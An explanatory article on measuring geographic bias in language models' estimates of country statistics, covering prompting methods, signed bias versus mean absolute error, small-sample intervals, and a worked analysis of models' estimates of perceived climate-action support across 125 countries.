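# Geographic bias in language models' estimates of country statistics: signed bias and accuracy

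## Asking a language model for a country's statistics

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers by repeating this prediction. The training text includes encyclopedias, news reports and statistical publications, so a user who asks for infant mortality in Chad or income per head in Portugal will usually get a number. Researchers can compare many such numbers with the published figures, and some look for geographic bias, a tendency to estimate too high for some parts of the world and too low for others.

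### Indicators and reference values

An indicator is a statistic with the same definition for every country, such as the share of people with electricity or the number of infant deaths per 1,000 live births. Researchers check the model's estimate against a published figure, called the reference value. For whole countries, this figure usually comes from the World Bank or a United Nations agency such as UNICEF, which collect data from national statistical offices and make them comparable across countries.

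Below the national level, reference values come from household surveys and from maps based partly on satellite images. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), for instance, takes its figures from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that interviews households in clusters about the size of a village or an urban neighbourhood. Its measure of wealth runs from 0, for a household with none of the listed assets, to 100, for one with all of them, and covers about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Where there is no survey, a statistical model can predict the same score from daytime satellite images and night-time lights.

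Such a map is also an estimate, and its accuracy varies by indicator. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, lists a model for the Philippines that combined satellite images with street maps and settlement data. The model accounted for 63 percent of the variation in household wealth but only 36 percent of the variation in access to electricity. When a language model disagrees with a map of this kind, either may be wrong, and official national figures have errors too.

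### Why people ask a model instead of a table

According to the OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026), a growing share of citizens, journalists and policymakers now get official statistics through chatbots, whose answers can omit the reference period or a revision note.

Language models have done poorly on at least one simple request for statistics. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested ChatGPT on economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, as given in the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same prompt 25 times. According to the blog Conversable Economist, in *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), ChatGPT scored 34 percent correct when they repeated the prompt within one conversation, 17 percent in separate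 conversations, and 14 percent when they had loaded the publication itself into the chat. Most of the wrong numbers that leading models give on this task are close to the truth, which makes them harder to detect (IMF, 2025), but they can still all be too high or all too low.

Other users want figures that no table contains. Some want to fill gaps in a dataset, which statisticians call imputation. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) compared eleven methods for this, five of them language models. Others want estimates for small areas. Ahn, Han and colleagues (2025), in *GeoReg*, had a language model choose informative features from satellite imagery and web maps, then fitted a regression to a few known values to estimate regional GDP, population and education in three countries. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026)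 prompted GPT-5.4 directly for neighbourhood incomes in three cities. The model placed the broad rich and poor areas correctly but gave adjacent neighbourhoods values that were too similar. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) generated answers to an American health survey for two states, and judged them a useful start for a small-area population model but not a replacement for the survey.

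Policy analysts have another reason to ask a language model, since official figures arrive late. A nowcast estimates a current figure before the statistical office publishes it. In *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, André, Bessec and Goulby (2025) prompted language models for French growth without giving them any data, and compared the answers with those of the models the Banque de France uses. The central bank's models did better in stable periods, while the language models did better in exceptional ones such as the Covid-19 pandemic. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tested four agents based on language models live on 16 American indicators. The agents did worse on average than the Bloomberg consensus of forecasters on 12 of the indicators.

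### Questions, ratings and probabilities

The simplest way to get a statistic from a language model is to ask for it, but the wording affects the answer. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) compared four kinds of prompt. An unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", gave the most accurate answers on average, ahead of a plain question and an instruction to think carefully first. When the prompt instead contained five worked examples, the model gave a usable answer on mortgage arrears for only a fifth of American counties. Answers also vary between attempts, so Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked the model each question ten times and averaged the answers.

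A second method asks for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 instead of a figure in dollars or deaths. It comes from *GeoLLM* by Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023), who used older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to make estimates for any point on the map. They found that coordinates alone did not give the models enough information about a point's location, so they added its full address, from neighbourhood up to country, and the ten nearest named places within 100 kilometres, each with its distance and direction. Both additions came from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples with known answers.

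Adding map data to the prompt made the ratings much more accurate. For a spot in Midtown Manhattan with a correct population-density rating of 9.0, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered 5.2 from the coordinates alone and 9.0 from the full prompt. Across the world, with 1,000 training examples, the map data raised the squared correlation between the model's ratings and the reference values from 0.22 to 0.73 (1 is a perfect linear fit). With 10,000 examples, it reached 0.78 for population density and 0.75 for household wealth, compared with 0.68 and 0.55 for a method that used night-time lights. Manvi and colleagues saw little difference between continents on their error maps, but their appendix reports an average error of 0.98 rating points for the less wealthy half of places and 0.88 for the wealthier half.

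Two features of this design limit what it can show about bias. First, a squared correlation stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same amount. Second, where an indicator was unevenly distributed, its values were sorted into 100 equally filled bins, so a rating gave a place's rank among other places rather than a quantity of people or money.

The extra examples used in fine-tuning may also add a bias or hide one, so Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, worked zero-shot, with no further training on the task. Models mostly failed to answer the GeoLLM prompt by itself, so they added a short preface explaining that the location came from a random sample of all inhabited places and that the model should rate it relative to the rest. With this preface, the models of that time ordered places well. Their Spearman correlation with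 the reference data, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from -1 to 1, reached 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.89 for average temperature. The paper compared orderings because the prompt did not define what a rating such as 5.1 or 8.3 should stand for.

Their paper also uses a finer way to read off a rating. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. Ordinary output at the most predictable setting shows only the likeliest one. The expected value weights every digit by its probability:

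expected first digit = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 7, 0.3 to 6 and 0.1 to 5. The most likely digit is 7, but the expected value is 4.2 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 6.5. Two places for which the model writes 7 can have different expected values, so this measure shows small biases that rounding would hide. Calculating it requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

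### Reading the internal activations

Before a model replies to a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. Buckmann and colleagues asked whether these contain better estimates than the reply does. In their main set-up, they gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the unfinished sentence about each place in the dataset and copied the 4,096 numbers that the 25th of its 32 layers produced at the last word. They then fitted a linear regression from those numbers to the published statistic. To test the regression fairly, they never split a region between the training and test data, so if one Ohio county was in the test data, no Ohio county was in the training data.

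For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written answer was at least as accurate as the regression. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days in arrears, the regression was much more accurate. On American counties and listed companies, its Spearman correlation averaged 0.16 higher than the written answer's for both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The regression still beat the written answer on most variables when trained on only 25 places or firms.

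Two further tests covered practical tasks, filling gaps in data and estimating statistics for small areas. Adding a condensed form of the activations to ordinary imputation methods cut the average error on the county data by 14 percent. For small areas, the regression was trained on American states and applied to counties, and similar tests were run for Germany and the European Union. The regression was usually more accurate than the model's written answer, but for population it did worse than random.

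The regression needs some known values for training, and these are scarcest in the countries where an estimate would be most useful. A variant that used no known values for the target statistic, and instead trained on the model's own written answers as rough labels, also outperformed those answers. But all the regional data came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the European Union, so the study doesn't show whether activations hold equally good information about countries such as Niger or Laos.

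### Recalling a figure and inferring one

A model can produce a correct number by recalling a published figure from its training text or by inferring an unseen figure from other information about the place in that text. The county data of Buckmann and colleagues show both. The written answers exactly matched the populations of many counties, especially large ones, which suggests recall. For other statistics, the answers clustered on a few values, as one would expect of guesses.

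When a model writes out intermediate steps, readers can see how it guesses. Asked about mortgage arrears in Atlantic County, New Jersey, the reasoning model QwQ-32B produced steps that started from a tentative national average, mentioned the county's economic difficulties and suggested a somewhat higher figure. Its answers used a median of 1,767 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 8 for the comparable model without reasoning. Reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, although it helped on the three county statistics where the model without it did worst.

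Recall and inference are rarely this easy to separate, but the distinction matters for any test of bias. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* reports that its language models did less well on private datasets than on public ones, presumably because the training material included the public datasets or text about them. With time series, the same problem appears as a gap between past and future. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could reproduce the broad course of the American economy from memory but missed much of the movement from quarter to quarter. In Alam, Boyle and colleagues' *ChatMacro* (2026), ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked comparable to standard benchmarks when it was told to pretend the date was in the past, but they were largely inaccurate and stale for months that were actually in the future. Checking a model against well-known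 national indicators also largely tests recall, so a good score is weak evidence of how well it would estimate missing figures.

A language model with web search can look the figure up, but it may still find the wrong one. A World Bank paper for the UN Statistical Commission observes that AI applications often take official data from secondary sources, such as news reports and other websites, so the figures may be inaccurate or out of date. Search can also have a geographic skew. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that four language models with search, answering local users in nine Latin American countries in their own language, drew on a smaller share of domestic news than the average search engine did. The study concerns news, but a chatbot looking for a national statistic also has to choose among sources.

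Connecting the model directly to an official database is safer. In the IMF's StatGPT, the language model only translates the user's question into a database query, and the figure comes back exactly as published. The World Bank offers a similar connection, and its *Data AI Chatbot* marks each number as verified if it came from the database and unverified if the model produced it on its own. Experiments on a model's own estimates have to switch such tools off, so their results do not describe products that use them.

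### Country groups and the error for one country

To find out whether errors follow a geographic pattern, researchers need to sort countries into groups. The usual scheme is that of the World Bank, which uses "country" for any territory that reports separate social or economic statistics, whether or not it is independent. Its seven regions are very unequal in size:

| Region | Economies |
|---|---|
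| Europe and Central Asia | 58 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 48 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 42 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 38 |
| Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan | 23 |
| South Asia | 6 |
| North America | 3 |

An average for North America thus rests on Bermuda, Canada and the United States.

The World Bank also sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the upper limits in force until June 2027, in dollars of 2025 income, as $1,175 for low income, $4,635 for lower-middle and $14,375 for upper-middle. Economies above that are high income. Region and income group overlap heavily among the poorest economies. On the World Bank's list for the fiscal year 2026, 21 of the 25 low-income economies were in Sub-Saharan Africa, so an apparent bias against a region may be a bias against poor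 countries, or the reverse.

Membership of the income groups changes every July, sometimes for purely statistical reasons. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census had lowered its population estimate by 11.7 percent. Jordan moved up after a revision raised the estimated size of its economy by nearly 10 percent. Two studies of the same model can therefore get different group averages just because they use income-group lists from different years.

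The signed error for a country is the model's estimate minus the reference value. In an invented example, the published figure for the share of a country's people who have electricity is 62 percent, and the model answers 55 percent. The signed error is 55 − 62 = −7 percentage points, an underestimate. An answer of 69 percent would give a signed error of +7 percentage points, an overestimate of the same size. The signed bias for a stated group of countries is the average of their signed errors.

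## Signed error and absolute error

When researchers average signed errors, an overestimate for one country cancels an underestimate for another, so a model can make large errors and still have a signed bias of zero. Researchers therefore also average the absolute errors, which shows how far off a model is but not in which direction. A model with a modest absolute error can still consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

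### Formulas and sign conventions

For a group of n countries with signed errors e₁, e₂, … eₙ, the three usual averages are:

signed bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

mean absolute error (MAE) = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

root mean square error (RMSE) = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The vertical bars remove the sign, so |−7| is 7. The sum covers every country in the test for the world figure, but only the region's countries for a regional figure, where n is the number of countries in that region. All three averages are in the indicator's unit, so errors in electricity access are in percentage points. Measuring errors relative to the reference value, or as errors in a country's rank, can lead to different conclusions about the same answers.

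Other fields call the signed bias "mean error" or "mean bias error", and the order of subtraction varies. NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, subtracts the observed value from the modelled one, so a positive result is an overestimate. The software package metrica subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative result is an overestimate. Comparing two published biases therefore requires knowing the order of subtraction used for each.

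RMSE weights large errors more heavily than MAE does. In an invented example, one model misses four countries by 5 points each, while another gets three of them exactly right and misses the fourth by 20. Both have an MAE of 5, but the RMSE is 5 for the first and 10 for the second. Statisticians have long disagreed about which measure to report. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error, while Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, argue against abandoning it. According to *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, the squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors (100 = 25 + 75 for the second model), so RMSE is never smaller than MAE. The choice matters less for geographic bias than it might seem,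 because both measures discard the direction of the errors.

### Why signed bias cannot exceed MAE

Add up all the overestimates in a group and divide by n, the number of countries. Call the result U. Then add up the sizes of all the underestimates, divide by the same n, and call the result D. Neither can be negative. By definition:

signed bias = U − D

MAE = U + D

If U is larger than D, the signed bias is positive and equals MAE − 2D. If D is larger, the signed bias is negative and its size is MAE − 2U. Since U and D cannot be negative, the size of the signed bias never exceeds the MAE. It equals the MAE only when U or D is zero, meaning that no two countries have errors of opposite sign.

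A second identity concerns the mean squared error, the square of RMSE. Write b for the signed bias and split each country's error into b and a remainder, so that eᵢ = b + dᵢ. The remainders add up to zero, because b is the average of the errors. Squaring gives

eᵢ² = b² + 2b·dᵢ + dᵢ²

Now average over the countries. The first term stays b², and the middle term vanishes because the remainders add up to zero. The last term becomes the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, which is their variance. So:

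mean squared error = (signed bias)² + variance of the errors

If a model has no bias, its RMSE equals the standard deviation of its errors (*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, 2022). The identity requires a variance calculated with a divisor of n. Some papers, including *Gaussian Process-Based Refinement of Dispersion Corrections* (2019), a chemistry paper, divide by n − 1 instead, which multiplies the squared bias by n/(n − 1). This factor is negligible for 200 countries but is 1.33 for a region of four.

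*Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* (Robeson and Willmott, 2023) includes a small made-up dataset that can be used to check both results. Its six signed errors are +3, −2, −2, −2, 0 and −3. The overestimates give U = 3/6 = 0.5 and the underestimates give D = 9/6 = 1.5, so the signed bias is U − D = −1 and the MAE is U + D = 2. The mean squared error is 30/6 = 5, which equals the squared bias of 1 plus the variance of 4.

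### Three models with the same MAE

Another invented example shows what a world average can miss. Three models estimate the share of people with electricity in eight countries, four in region A and four in region B. Model 1's estimates are 5 points too high for every country in region A and 5 points too low for every country in region B. Model 2's estimates are 5 points too high for two countries in each region and 5 points too low for the other two. Model 3's estimates are 5 points too high for all eight countries.

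| | Errors in region A | Errors in region B | MAE | World signed bias | Signed bias, region A | Signed bias, region B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +5, +5, +5, +5 | −5, −5, −5, −5 | 5 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Model 2 | +5, −5, +5, −5 | +5, −5, +5, −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | +5, +5, +5, +5 | +5, +5, +5, +5 | 5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

All three models have an MAE and RMSE of 5, both worldwide and in each region, so neither measure distinguishes them. World signed bias is nonzero only for Model 3. It is zero for both Model 1, which favours one region over the other, and Model 2, which does not. Only the regional signed biases differ across all three models.

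The distinction matters for comparing regions. Suppose the true averages are 80 percent in region A and 50 percent in region B, a gap of 30 points. Model 1 estimates 85 and 45, which widens the gap to 40 points. Model 2 gets both averages right. Model 3 estimates 85 and 55, so both averages are wrong but the gap is still 30 points. In general, the error in the estimated gap is the difference between the two regions' signed biases, and its size can be anywhere from zero to the sum of the two regional MAEs.

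Experiments with simulated survey answers show that MAE can reveal little about errors in the difference between two groups. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models simulate the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. On individual answers, scored from 0 to 100, the language models had MAEs of 24.3 to 26.1 points, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 of two ordinary regressions. The models also estimated the messages' effects, which were the differences in answers between people who had received a message and people who had not. These estimates were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt gave every model its lowest MAE but increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of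 model and outcome. Li and Ji compared experimental conditions, not regions, but in both cases errors that two groups share cancel in the difference, and opposite errors add up.

Some studies report direction more simply, as the share of a region's countries that a model overestimates. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), on the compensation that models set for a 60-minute delay, gives the percentage of countries on each continent that the models overvalue relative to GDP. Such a share would separate Models 1, 2 and 3, but it counts an overestimate of 0.1 points the same as one of 20. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests also looking at the size of the deviations.

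### A worldwide offset and a regional difference

Subtracting 5 points from every answer makes all of Model 3's estimates correct. The same kind of correction does not help Model 1, because its world signed bias is already zero. It is therefore useful to split a region's signed bias into a worldwide offset (the world signed bias) and a regional deviation (the regional signed bias minus the offset). Real models can have both. A model with biases of +8 in region A and +2 in region B (invented figures again) has an offset of +5 and deviations of +3 and −3. It overestimates both regions and exaggerates region A's lead over region B by 6 points.

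Applying the squared-error identity inside each region, and then once more to the regional biases themselves, gives a three-part version:

mean squared error = (world signed bias)² + variance between regions + variance within regions

The variance between regions is the average squared difference between each region's bias and the world bias, weighted by the number of countries in each region. All three models have a mean squared error of 25. Model 1's error consists entirely of variance between regions, Model 2's of variance within regions, and Model 3's of the squared world bias. A study that reported these three components would show which kind of error its model made.

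World signed bias is also a weighted average, and because the World Bank's regions differ in size, it is a poor guide to bias in the small ones. If a model were 10 points too high in all six South Asian economies and correct in the other 212, its world signed bias would be under 0.3 points.

Opposite regional biases can also arise when a model treats no region differently. The model may pull its estimates towards an average, a pattern called shrinkage, so that low values come out too high and high values too low. Robeson and Willmott call the resulting error proportionality error and separate it from the bias in the overall mean. In their river-flow data, a tree-ring reconstruction of the Upper Colorado River had an MAE of 2.12 billion cubic metres a year, of which the bias in the mean made up only 0.08 billion. Another 34 percent of the MAE was proportionality error, because the reconstruction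 underestimated years of high flow and, to a lesser extent, overestimated years of low flow. The same pattern across countries, with estimates too high for poor countries and too low for rich ones, would resemble Model 1, which has a world bias near zero but overestimates in one region and underestimates in the other.

### How one-directional the errors are

Dividing signed bias by MAE gives a number between −1 and +1. At +1 every error is an overestimate, at −1 every error is an underestimate, and at 0 the overestimates and underestimates balance. Values in between have a direct meaning, because U and D give

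share of total absolute error that comes from overestimates = (1 + ratio) / 2

In Robeson and Willmott's six-point dataset, the ratio is −1/2, so overestimates should account for a quarter of the total absolute error. They account for 3 units out of 12.

The ratio doesn't measure the size of the errors. A model that is 0.1 points too high everywhere scores +1, and so does one that is 30 points too high. The ratio also tends to be large in small groups. For a single country with any error, it is always +1 or −1. In a region of four countries with errors of equal size and random direction, all four errors have the same sign one time in eight. A ratio near 1 is therefore much weaker evidence of bias for the three economies of North America than for the 48 of Sub-Saharan Africa.

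### An interval for a region with few countries

The usual way to express this uncertainty is an interval around the signed bias. Its width depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors (with the n − 1 divisor) divided by the square root of n. For a large group, the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for tests of language models with many questions. For a small group, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the interval needs a larger multiplier from the t-distribution. The multiplier is 4.30 for three countries, 3.18 for four and 2.36 for eight, according to a table from NIST (2015), the American standards institute.

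Suppose a model's errors for an invented region of four countries are −2, −4, −7 and −11 points. The signed bias is −6, the standard deviation 3.9 and the standard error 1.96. With the multiplier of 3.18, the interval runs from −12.2 to +0.2, so it just includes zero even though the model underestimated all four countries. The large-sample multiplier would have given −9.8 to −2.2, overstating the certainty. With eight countries and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −9.3 to −2.7.

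Small samples also cause problems for other methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and found that the large-sample formula gave intervals that were too narrow. The bootstrap, which redraws the data many times with replacement and measures how much the average varies, did too. Even with 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The simulations used right-or-wrong scores, so the exact shortfall does not apply to errors in percentage points.

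The t-interval also assumes that the errors are roughly symmetrical around their mean. That is doubtful for an indicator such as income in dollars, where one rich country can have an error larger than all the others combined. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates that for data with the skew of an exponential distribution, a 95 percent t-interval needs about 5,000 observations to be reasonably accurate on each side, which is far more than the number of countries in any region.

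Hesterberg recommends a permutation test for comparing two regions. The test pools the countries, reassigns the region labels in every possible way (or many times at random) and counts how often the difference in signed bias is at least as large as the observed one. For Model 1, there are 70 ways to divide eight countries into two labelled groups of four, and only two of them produce a difference of 10 points, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. The choice of test can change the conclusion when the groups are skewed and unequal in size. In a dispute over whether the telephone company Verizon repaired lines more slowly for its competitors' customers, one dataset had 1,664 repairs in one group and 23 in the other. The ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.0045, below the regulator's 1 percent threshold, while the permutation test gave 0.0171, above it.

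All of these methods require n to be the number of independent observations. Asking a model ten times about each of four countries produces 40 answers about only four countries, so each country's answers should be averaged before the calculation. Different indicators for the same country are not independent either, and neighbouring countries may share the same gaps in the training text. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for related groups of questions, and on one reading-comprehension test the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one.

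Researchers also disagree about whether such an interval means anything when a test already includes every country in a region. Pollet (2013), in *Much ado about p*, argues that statistical inference makes little sense once a researcher has sampled nearly all of the world's countries. Quillien (2015), in *Population finiteness is not a concern for null hypothesis significance testing*, replies that researchers with complete data are usually not interested in a finite population. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, takes an intermediate position that fits language models well. A sampling error is not useful in an election with full turnout, because nobody wants to generalise beyond the votes cast. It may be useful for a complete register of cancer cases if the aim is to learn about future cases, but the researcher has to name that wider group.

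By this reasoning, a study can state without an interval that a model underestimated electricity access in South Asia by 4 points on average in a particular test, but it needs one to suggest that the model would err in the same direction with other wording, in another year or on a similar indicator. The interval reflects only the variation between countries, so repeating the test with other prompts and indicators is better evidence. For the smallest regions, a list of the country errors is more informative than any interval.

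### Perceived support for climate action in 125 countries

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports figures from which both signed bias and MAE can be calculated. Its reference values come from a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published as *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then what share of others in their country they thought would do so. People almost everywhere underestimated that share. Averaged over countries, actual willingness exceeded perceived willingness by 28.70 percentage points, a difference Powdthavee and Geiger call the perception gap.

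Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked four models, released in 2024 and 2025, to estimate the perceived willingness in each country. They used eight versions of the prompt, ranging from the country's name alone to a full description with average age, education, religiosity, income, inequality, temperature and the actual share of willing people. They also gave the models a general instruction not to use remembered survey results.

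The sign needs care in this study. The models estimated perceived willingness, but the paper reports their averages as gaps, meaning actual willingness minus the model's estimate. The actual willingness is the same known figure in the observed gap and in the model's gap, so a gap that is too small means an estimate of perceived willingness that is too high. The signed bias of the estimates is therefore the observed gap minus the model's gap. (The paper also prints the gaps of individual countries with a minus sign, such as −36.69 for Peru, although its average has none.)

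The gaps and MAEs in the table come from the full description. The signed biases and ratios are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

| Model | Mean gap implied by the model | Signed bias of the estimates | MAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.44 | +13.26 | 13.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.20 | +14.50 | 14.77 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.03 | +4.67 | 7.00 | 0.67 |
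| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.26 | +1.44 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

Nearly all the error in GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's estimates came from overestimating how optimistic people were about their fellow citizens. About two thirds of Claude's total absolute error came from overestimates and one third from underestimates, so its errors largely cancelled. For GPT-4o mini, the signed bias is slightly larger than the MAE, which the proof above shows is impossible for a single set of countries. This happens because the signed bias is averaged over all 125 countries, while the MAE is averaged over ten random test sets, each containing a fifth of them, so the ratios are approximate. The supplement gives mean errors of 1.8 points for Claude and 4.9 for Llama, close to the figures in the table.

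Bias and MAE must come from the same prompt version to be compared. GPT-4o mini's MAE was 8.99 when it received only the country's name, and its bias was 13.26 when it received the full description. Dividing that bias by that MAE would give a ratio of about 1.5, which is impossible within one version because bias can't exceed MAE in size. The difference between the two versions also suggests where the upward bias came from. Adding the actual willingness to the country's name lowered Claude's MAE from 7.56 to 5.35 but raised GPT-4o mini's from 8.99 to 13.82. In Powdthavee and Geiger's regressions, GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave the supplied figure more weight than it has in the survey data. People's guesses about others are far below that figure, so a model that stays close to it will guess too high.

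An interval for the signed bias has to use the errors country by country. The published intervals for the average gap, 27.17 to 30.24 in the survey and 25.51 to 29.00 for Claude, overlap, and a reader might conclude that Claude had no lean at all. But both averages cover the same countries, and their gaps rise and fall together (r = 0.77), which makes the difference between them more certain than either average. The variance of the errors follows from the two standard deviations s and the correlation r:

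variance of errors = s²(survey) + s²(model) − 2 × r × s(survey) × s(model)

The published intervals imply that the errors have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points for Claude and 7 for GPT-4o mini. The 95 percent interval for the signed bias is roughly 0.3 to 2.6 points for Claude and 12.0 to 14.5 for GPT-4o mini, so Claude's bias is small but probably real. By the squared-error identity, the bias accounts for about 5 percent of Claude's mean squared error and nearly 80 percent of GPT-4o mini's. Subtracting 13 points from every answer would therefore remove most of GPT-4o mini's error, but a uniform correction would reduce Claude's error by almost nothing.

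Powdthavee and Geiger do not report signed bias by region, but the ratios limit what it could be. If nearly every error of GPT-4o mini is an overestimate, it cannot have underestimated any sizeable region by much. Its errors resemble those of Model 3, possibly with added regional deviations. Claude's world bias of 1.44 and MAE of 4.60 allow more possibilities. Its errors could be scattered, as in Model 2, or they could be overestimates on one continent and underestimates on another, as in Model 1.

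In the study, all four models had larger absolute errors in countries with lower GDP per person and in countries where fewer people use the internet. GDP per person accounted for 11 to 27 percent of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet use for 8 to 24 percent. The link was strongest for Gemini, whose error had a correlation of −0.52 with GDP per person and −0.49 with internet use. By continent, Claude's MAE was lowest in Europe and highest in Asia. Llama's was lowest in Europe and Africa and highest in South America, which only partly fits the link with income.

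These regressions use absolute errors, so they do not show the direction of Claude's and Llama's errors. They do for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, because a larger absolute error from these models is nearly always a larger overestimate. Both models must therefore have overestimated perceived willingness more in poorer and less connected countries than in richer ones, in addition to overestimating it worldwide. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this pattern to training data that underrepresent such countries, but Gemini's results allow another explanation. Its implied gaps varied only about half as much between countries as the observed gaps and were nearly unrelated to them (r = 0.15). A model that gives almost the same gap everywhere makes its largest errors where the true gap is largest, so if perception gaps are wider in poorer countries, the pattern could appear even if the training data covered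 those countries well.

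## How scale, direction and weighting change the apparent bias

An error of 500 dollars is trivial for Norway's income per head and very large for Burundi's. Researchers therefore often convert errors to percentages, logarithms or ranks before averaging them. They also have to decide how much weight to give each country and how to group countries into regions. Each decision can change which region appears to have the worst estimates, and some can reverse the direction of a region's apparent bias, even though the model's answers stay the same.

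### Four scales for one error

With M for the model's estimate and R for the reference value, the signed error used so far, here called the raw error, is M − R. Three other scales are common (ln is the natural logarithm):

percentage error = 100 × (M − R) / R

logarithmic error = ln(M / R)

symmetric relative error = (M − R) / (the larger of M and R)

For a single country, all four have the same sign. They differ in how heavily they count each country in an average. Suppose a model doubles the true value for one country and halves it for another (invented figures):

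| Scale | Truth 100, estimate 200 | Truth 200, estimate 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Percentage error | +100% | −50% | +25% |
| Logarithmic error | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Symmetric relative error | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

If a model estimates 200 for a true value of 100, and 100 for a true value of 200, the errors cancel on the absolute and logarithmic scales but average +25% on the percentage scale, which divides the same gap of 100 by 100 in the first case and by 200 in the second. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that swapping the estimate and the truth changes the size of a percentage error. The swap does not change the size of a logarithmic error, which *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) describes as a useful property of that scale. With base-10 logarithms, as used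 in *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), a study of charts for very large value ranges, an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

Exponentiating an average logarithmic error turns it back into a ratio, so an average of +0.10 means that the estimates are typically e^0.10, or about 1.105, times the true values. *Predicting Memory Compiler Performance Outputs using Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2020) describes the symmetric signed percentage bias, which converts this ratio into a percentage that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so a typical doubling becomes +100 percent and a typical halving −100 percent.

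*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) used the size of the symmetric relative error to compare indicators with very different ranges. This measure never exceeds 1 for positive values, so it barely distinguishes a tenfold miss (0.90) from a hundredfold one (0.99). Suppose regions A and B each have two countries. A model gets one country in A exactly right and overestimates the other a hundredfold, and its estimates for both countries in B are twice the true value. The average symmetric relative error is 0.495 in A and 0.5 in B, so B looks slightly worse, but the average logarithmic error is 2.30 in A and 0.69 in B, which makes A look far worse.

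"Symmetric" error can also mean the difference between the estimate and the truth divided by their average. With a true value of 100, this formula gives an error of 0.40 for an estimate of 150 and 0.67 for an estimate of 50, so it penalises an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same raw size. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) calls the formula significantly biased toward large forecasts.

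### Choosing between a rich and a poor country

In another invented example, a model estimates a rich country's income per head at $45,000 when it is $50,000, and a poor country's at $1,500 when it is $1,000. The raw errors are −$5,000 and +$500, which average −$2,250. The percentage errors are −10% and +50%, which average +20%. The average changes sign because the rich country's error is larger in dollars and the poor country's is larger in percentage terms.

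Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, argues that no single ideal measure exists for places of very different size, because the seriousness of an error depends on who is judging it. Coleman began this work at the US Census Bureau, where an error of 500 people matters in a town of 1,000 and hardly at all in a city of a million. His formula for the seriousness of an error, with p positive and q negative, is

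loss = |M − R|^p × R^q

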